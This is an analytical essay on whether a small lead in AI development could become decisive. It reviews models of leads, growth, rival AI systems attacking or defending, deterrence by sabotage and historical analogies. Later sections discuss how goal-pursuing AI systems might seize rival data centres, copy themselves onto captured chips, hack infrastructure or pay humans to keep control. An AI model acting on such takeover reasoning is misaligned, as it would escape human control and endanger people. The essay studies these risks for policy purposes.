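The argument that a small lead could become decisive assumes that AI systems will do most AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share that a model leads does not measure how much faster the work gets done.

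Anthropic's formal assessments were more restrained. In June it judged that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research and in line with the expected trend of improvement, and testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supported this judgement. In July it found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff and did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

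OpenAI went further in November, when it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defined that threshold in 2025 as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The finding covers only released models, so an internal model may have met the threshold earlier.

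Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If such help were already compounding, the frontier should be accelerating. Models without this kind of reasoning improved at about 6 points a year. The frontier sped up when this one new method arrived and has kept roughly the same pace since, rising 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra came in slightly above that line, but one model is not enough to show a faster trend.

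AI may still have contributed to research despite the steady line. Developers greatly increased their spending over the same period, and help from AI may have offset the growing difficulty of further progress. A one-point gain on the index also may not represent the same amount of research at 160 as at 140. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that released models had shown no sustained acceleration by the autumn of 2026, but it is too indirect to establish how close one might be.

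If progress sped up, a developer that trailed by the same amount of time would trail by more points. At 14 points a year, a developer that is seven weeks behind is about 2 points behind. At ten times that rate, it would be about 19 points behind, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

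## Models of whether an AI lead grows or fades

Much of the dispute over whether a small lead in AI could become decisive is about whether the gap in time or the gap in capability matters.

### How long a lead would have to be

Paul Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many projects would share in the progress, so the leader's rivals would always be close behind and could combine against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that progress would be continuous, but still put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

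He starts from military history and borrows the Elo ratings of chess, where a 400-point advantage means roughly a 90 per cent chance of winning. By his estimate, on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state would have had that advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 combined. He reasons that if technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be worth as much as 30 years was then.

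Nobody can test such a comparison, and Kokotajlo admits he is not a historian. The comparison is also more convincing about battles than about conquest, because the Germans of 1939 would still have had to occupy and govern the territory they won.

Kokotajlo describes a simple model of how a project could get so far ahead. In it, projects discover innovations and either publish or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the largest private hoard has the most to work with. It can pull away from the second-best project without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. Leaks would reduce its lead, but he thinks leaks and spying depend on people and would not speed up along with research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed,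 but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI company.

He imagines a one-year lead that shrinks to six months during the transition, and treats those six months as equal to 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. A speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make six months equal to only 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range falls short of his 30-year standard.

Kokotajlo has two answers to the objection that rivals would join forces. He thinks sharing AI research is harder than joining an embargo, because progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would amount to one more project, which could then gain the decisive advantage. But if a coalition of ten countries stops a would-be hegemon, balancing has worked, whatever the coalition does next.

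### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A few months later he realized that he had mistakenly treated a lead measured in ideas as a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months to find those 300 ideas, and the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the rival lacks to stay three years ahead.

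He compares the race to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project shares nothing, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

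Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up is therefore about as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Faster progress shortens the lead a project needs and the lead it has by the same factor, so acceleration alone doesn't bring any project closer to dominance.

Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but kept parts of it. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that technology projects often have leads of that length. But he no longer assumed that the leader could keep its lead. The leader would have to produce a large share of all progress itself, and he guessed, without giving a derivation, that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough. Today's AI developers are a few months apart, which is near the bottom of his range, and those gaps would matter only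 if they lasted through the speed-up.

### Striking before a rival can defend itself

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also measure the lead in time, but they ask whether the first powerful AI system could disable the second before the second had protected itself. They have in mind systems that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. Their *lag-attack-defence model* has four durations:

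- **Lag time** is how long after the first AI's takeoff the second one's begins.
- **Takeoff time** runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- **Attack time** is how long it then needs to prepare and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs to prepare a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence, and a completed defence always holds. Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the first AI wins if

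attack time < lag time + defence time.

In the lag-attack-defence model, the speed of takeoff therefore has no effect on who survives. Bostrom had argued that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up helps the leader. He imagined an AI that needs nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become superintelligent. With a six-month lead, the first project has a superintelligent system in month 12, while the second project's AI starts to drive most of its own improvement only in month 15. Bostrom's leader wins because its system is so much more capable. In the lag-attack-defence model, capability matters only if it changes one of the durations.

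Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each an average and a standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain it is. They work through two examples, here in days:

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.3% |

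In the first example, the second AI becomes safe 63 days after the first finishes takeoff, but the attack takes only six, which leaves the attacker 57 days to spare. The standard deviation of that margin is √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3 days, so the attack will almost certainly come in time. In the second example, the defence is ready after 18 days and the attack takes 30, so on average the attacker is 12 days late. The standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. To succeed, the attacker would have to beat that average margin by 2.75 standard deviations, which happens about 0.3 per cent of the time.

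These examples are illustrations, and their outcomes are nearly certain because the standard deviations are small. If lag and attack time in the second example each had a standard deviation of nine days instead of three, the first AI's chance of winning would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Someone without exact figures can still set a minimum for the chance of a single winner, because the first AI always wins if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. In another example, a person who expects a lag of months, but attack and defence times of days, puts that chance at 92 per cent or more.

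Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attackers to have the advantage, largely because of how cyberattacks work. Suppose a program has ten security flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have time to find one at random. The defender fixes the one it finds, but nine times out of ten the attacker has found a different one. If both have the resources to find all ten, the defender can fix every flaw and the attack fails. Attack is therefore easier when both sides invest little, but defence may gain the advantage as both invest more. The lag is likely to be shorter if many developers are competing, and longer if capability advances in unpredictable jumps.

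### What changes when the AI systems can choose

In the basic model the first AI always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then suppose that it weighs the likely consequences. Say that it values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40, and a failed attack at 30. It does best to attack if its chance of success is above one in seven. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, its chance of success must be above 70 per cent. Making failure worse for the attacker can therefore prevent an attack that would probably have succeeded. For the defender, being disabled is far worse than wasting some effort, so it will almost always prepare a defence if it sees any chance of finishing in time.

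Allowing either AI to attack or defend changes little. The second AI starts later, so its attack succeeds only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the first AI's defence time. In the second example above, the lag plus attack time would be 45 days and the defence time three days. The second AI also risks being undefended while it prepares an attack, so it will usually defend.

If neither AI knows which of them is ahead, defending becomes more attractive to both. Each has to consider that it may be the slower one, which makes its own attack less likely to succeed and an attack on it more likely. Uncertainty had almost the opposite effect among the Warring States, where doubt about who was strongest kept the rivals from uniting against Qin. Qin's neighbours needed one another, whereas each AI in the model can protect itself, so doubt makes it careful.

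A larger number of AI systems also makes a single winner less likely, because an attacker has to divide its resources among them and beat every one. If it had a 90 per cent chance against each of seven rivals, and the results were independent, it would beat all seven only 48 per cent of the time. But the results may well not be independent, since one newly discovered flaw might disable all the rivals if they ran on similar software.

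The model also assumes that AI systems will fight even when a bargain would leave both better off. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this with the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why states go to war instead of settling. Each side may hide its true strength, and may be unable to trust the other to keep a deal. If a weaker AI made concessions for peace, the leader could still gain by attacking afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. The model also has no way for one AI to help defend another.

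### When bigger economies grow faster

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the rest. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He considers what happens after *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) arrives, which he takes to include the automation of physical as well as mental work.

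For most of recent history, rich economies have grown at fairly steady rates. If two countries both grow by 2 per cent a year, the ratio between them never changes. AGI could alter this, because a country could turn its output into more workers by building computers and robots, and those workers would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson describes this with the equation

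Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. It follows that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its size. Suppose k is 0.01, time is in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1:

| Year | Larger country | Its growth rate | Smaller country | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
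| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it must stop applying before then. While it applies, the two countries behave like Kokotajlo's cars. The smaller country follows the same path as the larger, always 50 years behind. The ratio of their outputs grows so sharply only because that path becomes so steep.

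For one country to end up with nearly all the world's output, economies would have to double every couple of years. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much, but he thinks economies might eventually double within weeks.

### Trade, chip machines and copying

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so the relevant size is the trading bloc's. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with one another and had the same technology, together they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

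The United States might reach that point through its lead in AI. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and says that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The comparison works only for the ratio of American to foreign output, because the United States already produces about a quarter of world output and its share cannot rise eightfold. If the ratio rises from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share becomes 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

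A coalition that outgrew the rest might not stay together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of them can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first coalition. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition of countries together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

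But no country can make everything it needs. A country that cut itself off from ASML would have to rediscover how to build EUV machines before it could make more of the best chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would then still have more than half of the total, and it would soon recover if growth were fast enough. This assumes that both sides lose equally. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output fell to a third and the others fell only to half, each side would have 20 per cent of the original total, and the leader would lose its majority. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and that would give the leader time to replace what it imports.

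He finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented, much as AI developers reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning models. American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign customers, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an AI system showed workers in a German factory how to build a new kind of robot, both the robot and the factory would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales.

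How much copying would help the followers depends on how good their own AI is. Kokotajlo's argument that leaks and spying happen at human speed is strongest if one country has advanced AI and the others have only human engineers. By the time those engineers understood a new machine, it would be obsolete. If the followers have AI that is nearly as good as the leader's, that AI can speed up copying as well as invention. Davidson mostly considers this second case.

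He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to make that effort, by extending their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government could also do it.

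A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. These could far exceed the resources on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. Other countries could catch up once the leader's technology stopped improving, but they could not recover the resources it had already taken. Limiting each country's claims in proportion to its economy would preserve the leader's share without increasing it.

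A single company would have a harder task. In the Forethought essay's scenario, the company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's within nine months. Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI and judged the scenario unlikely. He later thought it somewhat more plausible, because AI might improve a great deal before the race to build factories began.

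Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent any of this. But balance-of-power theory would lead us to expect force from countries that could see themselves being outgrown. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal might also survive with a tiny share of world output.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The economist Sytsma (2026) models copying and growth together in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that keeps widening through economic feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance by its own policies. Such a lead need not give the leader military dominance.

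His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can replace human labour completely. It tracks the gap between them in technology (T), in how widely each uses AI (D, for deployment) and in hardware (H). With G for the income gap and a prime for the yearly rate of change, the three equations are:

T′ = φ + aT + βD*

D′ = ξ + ρT + bD − τ × (D − H, if positive)

H′ = ψ + μG + cH

The gaps are logarithms, so zero means the blocs are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The first term in each equation is a temporary head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months.

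In the first equation, the technology gap also depends on its own size (aT) and on what the leader learns by using AI more widely (βD*). The leader can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so D* is the smaller of D and H. In the second equation, better technology encourages wider use (ρT), imitation closes the gap (b is negative), and a shortage of hardware holds back deployment (τ). In the third, a richer leader buys more hardware (μG), while its existing hardware lead tends to erode (c is negative).

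The most important number is a, the yearly rate at which the technology gap would grow or shrink without the effects of the other two gaps. If a is −0.14, copying would halve the technology gap in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up. At 0.1, the gap would double in seven years.

The gaps can also widen when a is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when β × ρ is greater than a × b. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so that imitation is fairly quick and a × b is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the gaps widen, because the leader's technology and experience improve each other faster than the follower can copy either. When hardware is scarce, income can create a similar loop, in which the leader earns more, buys more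 hardware, and learns from the extra use.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew most of them at random from wide ranges and followed each simulated race for 20 years. He did this for four lengths of head start, and for investment that responds quickly or slowly to higher productivity. His counts imply about 4,000 runs in total. Averaged over the eight combinations, they ended as follows:

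| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The blocs converge | 21% |
| The gaps widen, but income differs by less than 100-fold | 28% |
| The leader's income becomes at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to become 100 times as rich in 20 years. In the middle row's runs, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. A longer head start made 100-fold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

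Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive value of a, meaning that AI progress was self-reinforcing. In another 80 runs the gap came mainly from income and hardware, and in the remaining two it came mainly from learning through wider use.

Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap and tested whether the follower could have prevented it by acting when the leader was five times as rich. One policy, *full-stack denial*, restricts the leader's access to computing power and slows its research and hardware growth. The other, *ecosystem containment*, makes it harder for the leader to spread its AI in other countries. This is how often each kept the gap below 100-fold:

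| Policy | Strength | AI progress self-reinforcing | Not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even strong denial usually failed against self-reinforcing progress, and when it failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier raised its success rate to about 25 per cent. The figures in the last column are rough because they come from only about 80 runs.

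### How much the result depends on one range

Sytsma drew the parameter *a* from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and in his model a positive *a* always makes the gaps widen. So at least about 62 per cent of the runs were bound to diverge, whatever his other numbers were. Of the remaining runs, a little over half converged.

The contrast is sharper for the 100-fold gaps. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value of *a*, and 78 per cent of those ended with a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but put the chance of self-reinforcing progress at 10 per cent would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent. The simulations are good evidence that this feedback matters more than the others, but they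 cannot show how likely it is.

The case for the upper limit of 0.50 is weak. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumes that only the leader automates, that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed is unavailable to the follower. He chose the last two fractions largely for simplicity. If the follower automated its own research a few months later, it would be in the position of Kokotajlo's second car, and a constant advantage lasting 20 years would be hard to justify.

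Intervention also does poorly partly because of the strength Sytsma assigned to the policies. Strong denial lowers a by 0.06. If a is 0.25, the middle of the positive range, it falls only to 0.19, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better in the model, though Sytsma may be right that no government could achieve that so late.

The model also simplifies by assuming that the follower copies at the same proportional rate however far behind it is. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a runaway lead would level off at a very large size. The models of competing firms also differ on whether catching up gets easier as the gap grows.

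He also leaves out alliances, trade in goods between the blocs, and AI systems that escape human control. The model has only two blocs, so no third country can help the follower or join the leader. A coalition can appear only as a follower that was united from the start. The model therefore excludes both the difficulties that ruined the alliances against Qin and late coalitions like the one that defeated Napoleon.

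## What separates the plural cases from the consolidated ones, and which conditions AI systems share

Sytsma's model leaves out alliances, geography and courts, all of which mattered in some of the historical and industrial cases. The table compares the four cases from world politics and the three from industry on five conditions that might explain their outcomes.

| Case | Could a winner use what it took? | Did laggards catch up? | Did rivals combine in time? | Did barriers or outsiders stop the leader? | Was there an authority above? | Outcome |
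|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warring States China | Yes, after Qin's reforms | Partly, but too slowly | Sometimes, but never all six | No | No | One state |
| Rome and the Greek east | Yes, as soldiers | Hardly | No, several joined Rome | No, Rome was the outsider | No | One state |
| Europe, 1495–1945 | Seldom for long | Often, if not always by copying | Late, but in time | Yes | Hardly | Several great powers |
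| United States after 1991 | It had little to gain by conquest | China did | No | Partly, through nuclear weapons | Hardly | One leader, then a strong rival |
| Leading-edge chipmaking | Yes, as orders and revenue | Less and less | They tried, without lasting success | No, high costs kept newcomers out | Yes | Three firms |
| American web search | Yes, as queries and revenue | Hardly | No | Not so far, though chatbots might | Yes, but a slow one | One dominant firm |
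| AI developers since 2023 | Only for months at a time | Yes, within months | No | No | Yes | Several firms |

### Which conditions fit the outcomes

The ability to use gains best separates the consolidated cases from the plural ones. Qin taxed and conscripted the people it conquered, Rome took soldiers from defeated neighbours, and TSMC and Google used revenue from customers to fund their next round of investment. European conquerors seldom kept what they won long enough to benefit much. Hui (2010), in *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe*, quotes a description of the European system in which "losers rarely are divided up at the end of the war", though Poland was a large exception. The United States fits this pattern least well, because its lead came from a rival's collapse rather than from anything it captured.

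Whether laggards caught up distinguishes the plural cases from the consolidated ones almost as well. AI developers reproduce a leader's methods within months, while Bing could not reproduce what Google had learned from its users. The Warring States are an exception, because they copied one another for centuries and Qin, which began as a laggard, still conquered the rest. Copying preserves a plural system only while followers close the gap faster than the leader can use its gains to widen it.

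Coalitions do not reliably predict whether rivalry will last. Qin's rivals formed eight coalitions and won several times, yet Qin conquered every rival state. AI developers have formed no coalition against OpenAI, and several still compete with it. Barriers can preserve rivalry or limit it, depending on whom they protect. The English Channel helped preserve it by protecting a state that could resist a conqueror, whereas the cost of a new chip factory limits it by protecting the leading chipmakers from newcomers.

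The presence of an authority above the rivals does not distinguish the plural cases from the consolidated ones either. Google's search engine and the American AI developers operate under the same courts, but search has consolidated and AI development so far has not. Among states without such an authority, some groups have stayed plural and others have consolidated. Law does rule out conquest as a route to consolidation, so TSMC could not seize Intel's factories by force.

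### How little seven cases can prove

Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them, so some apparent patterns will be accidents. If someone answered one question for all seven cases by tossing a coin, the answers would match the outcomes in at least six cases one time in 16. With five questions answered this way, the chance that at least one would match that well is about 28 per cent. The answers in the table also required judgement, and knowing that Qin won makes it easier to conclude that Qin could use its gains.

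The cases are not independent. Google appears in two of them, AI developers depend on TSMC's chips, and the United States owed much of its later position to the last of Europe's great wars. Their classification is also debatable. Leading-edge chipmaking still has three firms, and counting it as plural would leave three consolidated cases instead of four.

AI developers have also been competing for less than four years. A similar table drawn up in 356 BC would have listed China among the plural systems, because its balance had by then lasted for three centuries. The cases are therefore more useful for identifying mechanisms than for estimating how likely consolidation is.

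To apply those mechanisms to AI, suppose several AI systems pursue their own goals, each running on chips that it or its owner controls. Most published arguments concern states racing to build such systems, but much of the reasoning carries over to rivalry among the systems themselves, because a state and a rival AI would have to disable the same data centres to stop a leader.

### Capturing computing capacity

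Qin needed officials, garrisons and forced resettlement to profit from conquered land. An AI system that captured a rival's data centre could delete the rival's model and run its own on the same chips. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI can make as many copies of itself as its computing resources allow. The winner would not have to train officials or wait a generation for its new subjects to become loyal.

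But the loser may be able to destroy its resources before the winner captures them. Suppose three systems have 5, 3 and 3 units of computing capacity, and the strongest loses 1 unit in defeating one of the others. If it captures all 3 of the loser's units intact, it ends with 7. If the loser wrecks 2 of them first, the winner ends with 5. It then has one rival fewer, but its gains are not cumulative because it has no more capacity than it started with.

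Data centres are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the largest hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Data centres are also easy to switch off. If an attacker takes one over through the network, somebody on site can end that control by cutting the power.

Chips could also be built to resist capture. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed security processor that would sit with each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and could check and restrict how the owner uses the chip. The processor would disable itself if anyone tried to tamper with it, so a captor might be left with unusable hardware.

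Data centres also need people to repair them and keep them supplied with electricity and spare parts. Bengio and colleagues think an AI without capable robots could still pay people to do such work, influence political leaders or hack infrastructure. This weakens the constraint but doesn't remove it, because people offered payment can refuse it or inform the police. A captured data centre would therefore be more useful to an AI system than captured farmland was to Qin, but only if the system or its allies could hold the site.

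### Copying when few humans do the research

A trained model is a set of files. A company that steals them acquires the leader's abilities as of the day of the theft, whereas Qin's neighbours needed years to imitate a reform. Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most leading AI companies is lax enough for well-resourced states to obtain their secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

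Several of the ways AI developers now learn from one another, such as hiring and gossip, depend on people. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would know anything useful to rivals. A leading developer that valued its lead more than its revenue could also keep its best model private, so rivals couldn't train on its outputs.

Theft could still break this secrecy, but a thief with far fewer chips would not become the leader's equal. To keep up, the thief would have to steal repeatedly as the leader improved its model, or have enough computing capacity to continue the research itself.

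Theft may also be less useful to an AI system than to a company. A company that runs a stolen model gains a product, but if the leading system has goals of its own, a rival system that runs a copy of it gives the leader a foothold on the rival's hardware. The rival would need to learn the leader's methods without taking on its goals, perhaps by studying its research or training on carefully chosen outputs. Nobody knows how well that would work between such systems. The rapid copying among today's developers is therefore weaker evidence about AI systems than it appears.

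### Recognising a leader and trusting its promises

Doubt about which state was strongest helped Qin, and AI capabilities are harder to compare than armies. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count them like planes or missiles, and that existing tests are imprecise. Two sides could therefore each expect to win. One side also might not know that a covert cyberattack had weakened it before the confrontation.

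In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, but a developer that hopes for a decisive lead has good reason to hide its progress.

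AI systems could negotiate an alliance in much less time than envoys took to sail from Rhodes to Rome. But a leader could also prepare an attack faster, so fast negotiation alone would not protect its rivals. Threatened rivals would also have to decide whether to believe a leader's promise to leave them alone.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for the United States, asking how it could persuade other countries that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival. This is difficult partly because penalties that matter to a state today may be trivial once it is far more powerful. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had the lead, and then break the promise. Governments and their aims also change, so even a sincere promise may not last.

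They think reassurance is more feasible if the other countries doubt that such a lead is possible, or expect it to be temporary. A modest increase in confidence might then be enough to prevent a war. Reassurance could be harder among AI systems, because a developer may retrain a system every few months and change its aims in the process.

Special hardware might replace some of this trust with evidence. The processors that Aarne and Petrie describe could confirm what a chip had been used for and restrict its future use. If two blocs distrusted each other's designs, each chip's work could pass through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

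An international body would still have to check the devices themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample, for example one in a thousand. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore works fairly well against a secret training project, which would need many chips. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

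Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the volume with Kreps, are pessimistic about ordinary arms control. Civilian and military AI often do the same things, so inspectors would need access to economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to be visibly different from civilian ones. This might help states monitor one another's armed forces, but a decisive lead could come from a civilian research project.

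### Sabotage as a form of balancing

Rivals could also balance by weakening the leader instead of strengthening themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to respond this way to any attempt to dominate through AI. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. A state considering an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI would expect rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have less reason to begin.

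Rivals would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally broader hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the proposal, call the threat "an effort to maintain some balance of power". They think it should apply above all to a project that hands AI research over entirely to AI systems, since this is the most likely way for a small lead to become decisive.

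An alliance may need every rival to join to defeat a leader with half the system's strength, but a single successful saboteur could be enough. If each of six rivals independently had a 30 per cent chance of disabling the leader's project, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a defence that stopped one cyberattack might stop them all. Each rival would also prefer to let another risk the leader's retaliation.

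The partition of Poland is a partial precedent for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Russia invaded in 1792, before the new Polish constitution could strengthen the state. But Russia was much stronger than Poland, whereas MAIM depends on weaker rivals being able to hurt the strongest.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons to doubt that states could reliably stop a rival's AI project through sabotage. Developers can restart training from the last version saved before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but the researcher had never seen them stop AI development altogether. A few games are weak evidence, though they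 fit the view that sabotage delays a project without ending it.

Delay may not deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of preventing it. Giving up is worth nothing, while continuing is worth 20 on average, minus the cost of the project. The threat works only if the project costs more than 20 or the rivals threaten to destroy something else as well. Threatening other targets strengthens deterrence but also makes a wider war more likely.

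Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. The threat could push a state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. It would also give rivals time to agree on inspections. They expect MAIM to hold for some years until states can replace it with something more stable, rather than to preserve the balance indefinitely.

Timing an attack is also difficult. *Refining MAIM* argues that fully automated AI research is too late a threshold, because a decisive lead might follow before rivals could respond. Developers could also approach the threshold in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Qin used similar tactics when it took land piece by piece. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, adds that states would find one another's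 progress harder to observe than MAIM assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a military response, yet no country has taken down its power grid. The point is fair for punishment, but ambiguity is less helpful to a state that must decide whether to bomb a data centre this month or wait for better evidence.

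Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to an open race but expect it only to slow AI development. They also argue that deterrence could become more dangerous if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other covert attacks, leaving missiles as the only threat. Sabotage is therefore most useful as a form of balancing while AI projects are poorly protected, and a rival that waits may lose every option short of war.

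### Barriers in networks and in the physical world

Distance weakened ancient armies, but an AI system in California can launch a cyberattack on one in Beijing about as easily as on one next door. Computer networks have no close equivalent to the geographic barriers that protected Britain and Russia, although a developer can disconnect its most important machines from the network.

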